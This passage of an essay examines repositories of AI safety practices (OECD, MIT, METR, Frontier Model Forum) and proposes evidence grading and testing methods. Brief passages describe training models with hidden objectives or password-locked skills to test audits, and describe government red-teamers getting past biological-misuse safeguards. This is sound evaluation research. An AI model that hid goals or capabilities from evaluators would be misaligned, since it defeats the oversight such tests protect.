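The OECD's entry for *Black Box Auditing and Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* also had no warning in December 2025. Kaye and Dixon had criticised this software over the four-fifths rule. The OECD invites people to describe their experience with each tool in the catalogue, which could provide useful evidence, but nobody had done so for this one.

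Repositories can list criticism of tools as a separate entry. The OECD lists a report that found tools for auditing AI in recruitment "often inadequate" for ensuring compliance with British equality law. The report appears in the same format as the tools, so someone who goes straight to a recruitment tool could easily miss it.

Despite the disclaimers, companies can present a listing as a recommendation. Holistic AI, which sells AI audits, called several of its products "approved tools" after announcing that the OECD had "accepted" them.

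### MIT's 831 mitigations

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's database covers more severe risks, and its creators are more open about what they have not checked. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) included only items that met their definition of a mitigation, "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Applying this definition literally would require evidence that all 831 mitigations work. But they took the mitigations from 13 prominent documents that proposed them, and they acknowledge that they did not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how the measures interact.

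The team chose documents that were widely discussed, followed their references, and searched for work by high-profile authors and organisations. They screened the results informally and left out anything not in English. Two government publications, one from NIST and one from the British technology department, supplied 373 of the mitigations, or 45 per cent. Another ten came from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

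Fifteen more are the proposals that Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell defended largely as ways to produce evidence. The database classifies them as actions that reduce risk.

According to the paper, each mitigation has an identifier, a name and a description. On its website, in *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also promises links to "supporting evidence", but does not explain whether this means test results or just the passage where a document recommends the measure. The initiative sensibly advises readers to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness", but this advice is in a file of instructions for AI assistants, which few human visitors are likely to open.

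Saeri and colleagues also warn that the number of entries in a category does not show how important it is. Testing and auditing has 127 entries and risk management has 125, while training models to follow human values and intentions has nine. These counts reflect what the 13 documents cover and how finely they divide it. Many entries do not specify which risk they are meant to reduce, so a researcher testing one would first have to decide what to measure.

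The paper gives no procedure for removing a mitigation that fails. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to follow it with a systematic review of frameworks to make the database more complete and the categories clearer. But this review could add hundreds of mitigations without any evidence that they work.

At least one study has tried to examine whether a framework of this kind reduces risk. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had a language model play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person running the AI system, and apply NIST's main AI framework to difficult cases. A language model then scored the 120 answers. The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into activities for their own jobs, but much more trouble connecting those activities to a decision that would plausibly reduce the risk. Real staff may behave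 differently, so the result only suggests where frameworks fail.

### Lists of what companies already do

METR and the Frontier Model Forum start from companies' own practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 METR had extended the comparison to twelve companies and nine elements, each included because companies had written it into their policies.

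All twelve policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only eight include conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A newcomer that copied only the elements found in all twelve might not have a reliable way to tell when a model was dangerous.

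All nine elements appear in the policies of the three companies that METR compared first, as one would expect if the comparison grew out of those policies. A valuable precaution that only a smaller company had adopted might not become an element. Still and Strang found similarly narrow sampling at the bank they studied.

METR does not present any of this as proof. *Published company policies*, the page where METR collects the policies, states that including documents is not "an endorsement of their substance" and that METR hopes to make criticism easier. METR also describes the example frameworks it has written as illustrations, not recommendations. But it helped invent these policies and offers to advise companies writing them, so a company could reasonably take its examples as a guide to what METR would like to see.

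The Frontier Model Forum writes about the practices of its own member companies. Its issue briefs have modest titles. Of the 18 on its list in July 2026, eight had "early", "preliminary" or "emerging" in the title, including *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The earliest of the eight, from July 2024, is *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. That title is a little odd, because calling a practice the best requires comparing it with others, which is hard to do early.

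The Forum was honest to use these labels, and they should make it easier to revise its advice. However, two years later no paper on the list was titled as a revised or final version of any of the eight. The Forum has published longer technical reports on some of the same subjects, such as capability assessments and safeguards, so its advice may have developed under other titles. A reader who finds only the 2024 brief would not know about those reports. The Forum also runs a scheme for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If members reported which safeguards had failed, the Forum could learn things that no outside publisher could.

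### How a recommendation gathers support

A measure can appear in a dozen documents without any new evidence that it works, even though the repetition makes it look as though a dozen groups independently reached that conclusion. Third-party audits are an example.

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Of those who replied, 98 per cent agreed that companies developing AGI should commission third-party audits of their models. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and the experts rated audits before release among the three strongest. "Effective" in that title refers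 to how well the experts expected the measures to work.

The MIT database includes 51 entries from Schuett's survey and 28 from Uuk's. It lists third-party audits as the first example under testing and auditing, a category to which 12 of its 13 source documents contributed. The sources are less independent than they appear, because some people worked on more than one of the 13. Saeri and colleagues' references show that Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys. Rishi Bommasani worked on Uuk's survey and the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and Stephen Casper worked on that report and the paper about evidence-based policy.

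Scorecards and databases of safety practices can also end up justifying each other. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had experts grade six AI companies in December 2024, and none did better than a C. MIT's researchers took 87 mitigations from this scorecard, more than from any other source except the two government publications. They took another 20 from a risk management framework by SaferAI, which also scores companies on whether they promise outside audits. A practice that earns a company marks can therefore be added to a database of actions that reduce risk. Anyone designing the next scorecard could then cite the database as a reason to give marks for that practice.

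The International AI Safety Report may be part of a similar loop. Its 2025 edition supplied 26 of the mitigations, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative advertises that the 2025 and 2026 editions cite its work. However, those citations may be to the initiative's separate database of risks.

Each of these stages produced an opinion, a recommendation or a promise. None of them added a comparison of companies with and without audits, or even a count of the dangerous flaws that auditors had found and companies had missed. The experts may well be right about audits, since an outsider has less reason to overlook a problem. But the later documents give little reason to be more confident in audits than the two surveys justified.

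Experts can also support a practice they barely understand. Saeri and colleagues note that 26 per cent of the people in Schuett's survey answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a system for handling all of an organisation's risks together. Schuett's team concluded that many of them did not know what it was. Yet all 13 documents recommend some form of risk management, and they define it differently.

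### The case for agreeing on terms first

Researchers cannot test a measure until they agree on what it is, which gives Saeri and colleagues a good reply to the complaint that they collected measures without testing them. Red teaming, for example, varies so much that if a trial found that one version prevented misuse, researchers would learn little about another. Shared terms would let researchers combine small studies, as doctors did with streptokinase, and would let companies report the same thing under the same name. The team also saw growing demand for a single collection, and thought it better to publish a draft and invite corrections than to wait.

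This justifies publishing a list of proposals, but not defining every proposal as an action that reduces risk, because the people who most need the list are the least able to tell which proposals reduce risk.

The four-fifths rule also shows that precise terms can help a bad measure spread. Programmers in any country could apply the formula because it was clear, and many probably never saw the regulators' warning that it was only a rule of thumb. The argument for agreeing on terms first is therefore strongest if testing follows soon, before people start to treat the terms as standards.

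### When the law refers to best practice

California lawmakers acted before the measures had been tested. SB 53 requires companies to have frontier safety frameworks and, in the words METR quotes, to "implement" and "comply with" them. A framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not list these practices or require a company to adopt any particular one. Still, a company that has to describe its approach in public will probably look at what its competitors have written, and comparisons like METR's make that easy.

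The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. That could be a better standard than consensus, because new research can change the state of the art even if no company changes its practices. But the two standards could be the same in practice if regulators judge the state of the art by what leading companies do. MIT's researchers have already used the code for their own list, taking 16 mitigations from its third draft.

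Both texts ask for some measurement. The code requires companies to define levels of risk that "are measurable", mainly by what a model can do, so the measurements are evidence of how dangerous the model is, not of whether the safeguards work. California goes further in one respect by requiring companies to describe in their frameworks how they use outsiders to assess whether their safeguards work. Those assessments could provide the evidence that the repositories lack if they include real tests and the companies publish the results.

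The California law also affects how easily a company can drop a measure. A company must comply with the measures in its framework. It can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Dropping a measure would be easy to justify if a trial had shown that it failed, but harder if the company only suspected it was useless, especially if all its competitors still promised to use it.

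## How a repository could avoid spreading untested measures

Publishers in medicine, social policy and policing have tried to grade the evidence behind their entries or remove old ones. Their experience suggests what a repository of AI practices could do and how people might get around its rules.

### Grading the evidence separately from the advice

Many medical bodies, including WHO and Cochrane, rate evidence with a system called GRADE. It works roughly like this:

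1. Reviewers choose an outcome, such as deaths. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high" certainty, and evidence from other studies usually starts at "low".
2. They lower the rating if the studies are probably biased, too small, inconsistent with one another, or measured something other than the chosen outcome. They also lower it if unfavourable results seem to be missing.
3. They can raise the rating of non-randomised studies, for example if the effect is very large.
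4. A panel then decides whether to recommend the measure strongly or weakly, taking costs and side effects into account.

A repository could rate Anthropic's test of its filters fairly high as evidence that they block attacks and very low as evidence that they prevent injuries, which the test did not measure.

Because a panel rates the evidence separately from giving its advice, it can strongly recommend a cheap precaution against a disaster while admitting that the evidence is poor. But panels can overuse this freedom. In 2014 Paul Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of WHO's strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these were probably justified, but a reader who notices only the word "strong" will be misled about the evidence.

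### A registry that lowered its standards

The US agency for mental health and addiction services, SAMHSA, started the National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (NREPP) in 1997. *Suspension of the National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices* (Green-Hennessy, 2018) describes how its rules changed. From 2007, studies had to meet minimum standards, and the registry published numerical ratings without an overall verdict. In 2015 SAMHSA dropped the minimum standards, cut expert reviewers from four to one or two, and began to label results as effective, promising or ineffective.

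Dennis Gorman, an epidemiologist, examined 113 programmes added between September 2015 and January 2017. The Social Innovation Research Center quotes his findings that the evidence for 14 per cent of them was a single report that had not been peer reviewed, and that another 45 per cent relied mainly on one journal article. The Sunlight Foundation's *A ‘Huge Loss’ or a Skewed Dataset?* (2019) reports that Gorman also found a conflict of interest in 87 per cent of the newer material, because the evaluators had ties to the programme's developers.

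SAMHSA added an "inconclusive" rating partly to discourage people from treating a listing as an endorsement, but Green-Hennessy found three programmes with that rating whose promoters still advertised them as "listed on NREPP". For some results, SAMHSA warned readers not to rely on its own effect estimate because the study was so weak, yet it still rated the programme "promising" in 78 per cent of those cases.

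SAMHSA suspended the registry and took it offline in the summer of 2018. The official in charge complained that developers had submitted the programmes themselves. Green-Hennessy replied that 356 of the 479 programmes had been reviewed under the stricter 2007 rules, so SAMHSA could have repaired the registry. She was not a neutral observer, having earlier written a paper with the registry's developer, but the registry's replacement supports her case. By April 2018, nearly half of the replacement's 138 resources were guidelines or expert consensus, and 11 were SAMHSA's own web pages, which called treatments evidence-based without citing any studies.

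The registry's problems came partly from irregular funding, which forced it to rely on developers' nominations in its early years. A repository would have the same problem if it waited for AI companies to submit their own practices.

Other American registries have also been open to gaming. *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility* (Mayo-Wilson, Grant and Supplee, 2021) examined ten federally funded registries. Only three considered whether a programme's developers had been involved in the research. None considered whether researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, and four looked for at least two studies with significant positive results.

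Researchers can easily satisfy a rule that counts positive studies if they measure many outcomes. Suppose five studies test a useless programme, and each outcome has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least two studies look positive is 0.6 per cent if each measures one outcome, but 31 per cent if each measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports the best.

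### What police and hospital repositories tried

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, publishes a toolkit of measures against crime. The College's *About the crime reduction toolkit and EMMIE framework* explains that each entry covers a measure's effect on crime, its mechanism, the circumstances in which it works, how to carry it out, and its cost. This format is more useful than a grade alone. A hospital could have learned from such an entry on bed alarms that they work only if a nurse can reach the patient in time.

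Researchers have not supplied most of that information, though. *How Strong is the Evidence-Base for Crime Reduction Professionals?* (Tompson, Belur and colleagues, 2021) examined 70 reviews of measures against crime. The reviews reported effects fairly well but contained very little about the other four subjects.

The College also runs a Practice Bank for newer ideas, which users can filter by how much testing each one has had. Police forces can submit a practice that nobody has evaluated and describe it as new or promising, but only the College's own staff can label it as having worked. The bank also accepts practices that did not work, so other forces can avoid them.

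The Joint Commission has removed requirements on a much larger scale. In September 2022 it began to review those that went beyond government rules. According to *Joint Commission official statement on standards review* (Perlin, 2022), the Commission would ask whether each requirement still addressed an important problem, whether it was redundant, and whether its benefit to patients justified the time and resources it took.

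The Joint Commission's first round removed 168 requirements in February 2023, 56 of them for hospitals (Petrovic, 2023, *Reducing the Burden*). That August it deleted or merged more than 200 others, nearly all outside its hospital programme (Joint Commission, 2023). In June 2025 it announced that it would remove another 714 hospital requirements (Joint Commission, 2025). The changes took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. The American Hospital Association reports a fall from 1,551 requirements to 774, but says the requirements were consolidated rather than eliminated. Hospitals may therefore have lost fewer duties than the totals suggest.

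Petrovic explains that in the first two rounds, reviewers looked for requirements that were at least three years old, had no basis in regulation, and had led to five or fewer citations in full inspections from 2017 to 2019. None of these criteria measured a requirement's effect. A rule that every hospital follows because it saves lives would attract few citations, and so would a pointless rule that is easy to follow. A useless rule that hospitals often broke would have stayed. The reviewers also looked into why each requirement had so few citations, but that is weaker than testing whether the requirement protected anyone.

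### Six rules for a repository of AI practices

A repository should record how many companies use a practice separately from what happened when someone tested it. The entry for third-party audits would then show wide support, but its results field would stay empty however many documents recommended them. Someone would have to trace each claim back to a test, if there was one. At two hours per entry, MIT's 831 mitigations would take one person about a year. The repository should still record how common a practice is, because a company may have had good reasons of its own for adopting it. Preferably, the entry would also note whether companies chose the practice independently or copied it.

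An entry should also state, before anyone runs a test, what result would count against the practice. The committee for the Melbourne trial of bed alarms did this when it set a limit on extra falls. Experts will take time to agree on such a limit, but a publisher can phase the rule in. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would soon require trials to register in advance, and registrations rose sharply just before the deadline. For the rarest disasters, there may be no feasible result that would count against a practice. The entry should then say so and set a limit for an earlier step, such as the share of attacks a filter must block.

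A repository could list an untested measure provisionally, with an expiry date. If nobody has tested the measure or given a good reason for an extension by then, it moves to an archive labelled "untested". The deadline gives the measure's supporters a reason to fund a test. It also limits how long a useless measure stays in use, and in the earlier hospital example such a limit greatly strengthened the case for early adoption. A good measure might lapse because nobody could afford to study it, so extensions should be easier to get for cheap, harmless measures and for those that can't be tested quickly.

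Publishing failures would correct some of the bias that comes from hearing mainly about successes. But companies have little reason to report them voluntarily, because a failure is embarrassing and may be used against them in court. A register of planned tests would help, since readers could see when a company had announced a test but never reported the result. A harder objection is that a practice may fail at one company because staff carried it out badly, so the entry has to describe exactly what they did.

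The people who developed or sell a practice should not grade it, although they can supply data and correct mistakes. Independent graders will be hard to find in AI, where many of the experts have worked for a leading company or helped to invent the practices. They may also understand the technology less well. A publisher could pair statisticians from medicine with AI researchers who have no stake in the practice, and pay them with money that does not come from the companies that submit entries.

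Finally, the publisher should review and remove entries on a fixed schedule, and give its reasons. A manager who drops a measure could then cite its published removal after an accident, and a company in California could use it to help explain a change to its frontier safety framework. The publisher might remove a measure that protects people. Where the harm is common, a randomised withdrawal like the one for bed alarms can test for this before the entry is removed.

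### Tests that do not need an accident

These rules achieve little unless someone can test the practices. Accident records are nearly useless for this, because labs would need centuries of them. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) argues that safety researchers should study everyday work instead of accidents. It also complains that industries adopt new safety ideas, such as safety cases, before anyone has tested them, and that researchers then elaborate these ideas instead of evaluating them.

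A company that plans to introduce a new procedure everywhere can start it at different times in different places. Suppose it has 40 product teams and wants all of them to hold a new safety review before each release. It could add five randomly chosen teams a month and compare the flaws users report in products from teams with and without the review. This method suits internal procedures and staff training. It works less well if teams start early because they have heard about the review, or if the review helps them notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

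Companies can test filters, refusal training and warnings by assigning them to users at random. If one conversation in 10,000 produces a seriously harmful answer and a new filter halves that rate, about 470,000 conversations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A company with a popular chatbot could collect that many very quickly. It would have to identify harmful answers by some means other than the new filter, because otherwise the filter's own mistakes would distort the results. Switching off an established protection against biological weapons for half of all users would be reckless, but the company could add a second filter for half of them instead.

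Planting known problems is a good way to test any practice that is meant to find them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, failed. One exercise with four teams is not much evidence, but it suggests that outside assessors may need more access than an ordinary customer has. Developers can also train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether a dangerous-capability test detects it.

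Independent replication means that a second group repeats a test without help from the first. It suits filters, benchmarks and the removal of dangerous training data, but it seems to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red team for its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie was the only coder.

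Comparing what two teams find also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in a model. One team finds 12, the other finds 10, and 7 are the same. The second team found 7 of the first team's 12, or 58 per cent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there would be about 17 in total (10 divided by 0.58). This estimate is too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. A company testing a real model, where nobody knows the total, should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum.

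| Test | AI practices it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a measure at different times | Internal reviews, staff training, monitoring of AI agents | Teams may start early, or report more flaws |
| Random assignment across live traffic | Filters, refusal training, warnings | Counts harmful answers, not injuries; attackers can open several accounts |
| Planting known problems | Red teaming, outside assessment, reviews of safety cases, dangerous-capability tests | Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones |
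| Independent replication | Filters, benchmarks, removal of training data, dangerous-capability tests | Two groups can share the same mistaken measure |

None of these designs suits a whole frontier safety framework. There are too few companies to compare, and the law now requires some of them to publish a framework. No one can run a fair trial of a promise to pause training in an emergency, either. Researchers can still test parts of a framework, such as whether its capability tests find a hidden skill.

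The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed much of a procedure for assessing safeguards against misuse. In its 2025 principles, the institute asks developers to state what their safeguards have to achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan further checks after release, and then explain why all this is enough. The first step is close to stating in advance what would count as failure.

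The institute also attacks companies' safeguards itself. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Time is a better measure than pass or fail, because the institute found a way past every system it tested, so all of them would have failed. A repository could record the time taken along with the attackers' skill and access, and repeat the test as attacks improve. It would still have to find out whether seven hours is long enough to make a real attacker give up.

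### A channel for reporting failures

Some failures are too dangerous to publish in full, because describing how someone got past a filter shows others how to do it. Companies already have a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate those models, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

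According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum has used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance on biological and cyber risks. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

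The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This includes some failed safeguards, such as a filter defeated by a jailbreak, but does not clearly include failed practices. A monthly review that has found nothing in two years fits none of the three categories, although other companies would save time by knowing about it. Adding a fourth category for practices that did not work would be a fairly small change.

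Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their own tests and safeguards. Publishing it in an outside repository is not one of those purposes. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Competition law also limits cooperation, because rivals that jointly decide to drop an expensive safeguard could look like a cartel. Members could report the result of a test without discussing what any of them will do about it.

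The Forum could publish totals, such as how many safeguard failures its members reported and how many of these their red teams had missed. Because the Forum has only six members, even totals might identify a company, so it might have to delay publication by a year or combine several kinds of failure. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for research that is hazardous or commercially confidential. A repository could use a similar scheme, with a public entry that gives the result and a restricted file that approved reviewers could use to check it.

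### An example entry for red teaming before release

The thresholds and dates in this entry are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | Two teams that did not build the model attack the version due for release, with its safeguards on. They work separately, with a fixed number of hours and attempts. The developer fixes each serious weakness or explains in writing why it has not. |
| Harm it should reduce | Misuse by people who get past the safeguards |
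| Common use | Standard at large developers, but methods vary and many may not use two separate teams |
| Do people carry it out? | Unknown for this version |
| Does it change what it acts on? | Red teams find many real weaknesses, and new attacks succeed somewhat less often than they used to. Other safeguards improved over the same period. |
| Does harm fall? | Not measured |
| Certainty | Moderate that it finds weaknesses; very low that it reduces harm |
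| Advice | Adopt provisionally for models that could help someone cause severe harm, because missing a weakness could be very costly |
| Do not conclude | That a model is safe because the teams found nothing |
| Planned test | An outside group plants 20 flaws of varying difficulty in a copy of the model |
| Result that would count against it | Either team finds fewer than 10 of the 20, in two tests running |
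| Cost | Staff hours and delay to the release, which each user should report |
| Who graded it | Two reviewers who neither sell red teaming nor work for a developer |
| Known failures | Public summary here; details of attacks in a restricted file |
| Expiry | Two years after listing |

The threshold of 10 separates good teams from bad ones quite well. A team that finds 70 per cent of the planted flaws on average has a 2 per cent chance of finding fewer than 10 in one test, whereas a team that finds 30 per cent has a 95 per cent chance. But the planted flaws have to resemble real ones, and a red team that learned what kinds to expect could pass by looking only for those.

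A failed test would be evidence against red teaming with the number of hours and attempts tested. The publisher might then list a version with more time or better access as a new provisional entry.

### Would the rules slow urgent protection?

A repository can list a measure provisionally on the day someone proposes it. This mostly avoids a problem that people who favour early sharing could raise, that a company will leave its models exposed while it waits for a measure to get a good grade. After the break-ins of summer 2026, for example, a repository could have recommended that companies check every test environment for an internet connection, without waiting for a trial.

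The objection is stronger for expensive measures. A manager who has to choose between safety and an earlier release could use the word "provisional" as an excuse to do nothing. Separating evidence from advice, as GRADE does, would help because the publisher could strongly recommend a measure while rating its evidence as very low. To avoid overusing such recommendations, the publisher should explain each one by comparing the cost of the measure with the harm it might prevent.

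Grading also takes time that experts could spend building safeguards. A small repository could start by grading the measures that cost the most or that companies most often cite as proof of safety, and give cheap precautions that nobody relies on only a minimal entry.

### Would the grades become rituals?

People would probably misuse a repository's grades to some extent. Some would use a listing as a badge even when the rating was poor, as happened with programmes advertised as "listed on NREPP". Companies could also run easy tests to earn a grade, and reviewers could fill in every field of an entry without thinking about whether the measure works.

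A publisher could forbid companies to mention a listing in advertisements without giving the measure's result for harm, and remove the entries of companies that break this rule. It could also test its reviewers by slipping in a study with a known flaw, or by having two groups grade the same entry independently. After a few years, it could check whether measures with high grades held up better in later tests than those with low grades. If they did not, it should change the grading system or drop it.

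Navaie's proposed code for AI safety research is meant to make claims easier to check, not to certify systems as safe, and it includes seven mechanisms against gaming. So far, Navaie has shown that people who applied the code to eight papers mostly agreed on the scores, but not that the code makes research more reliable. The six rules here are also untested as a package, so a repository that adopts them should give them an expiry date too.
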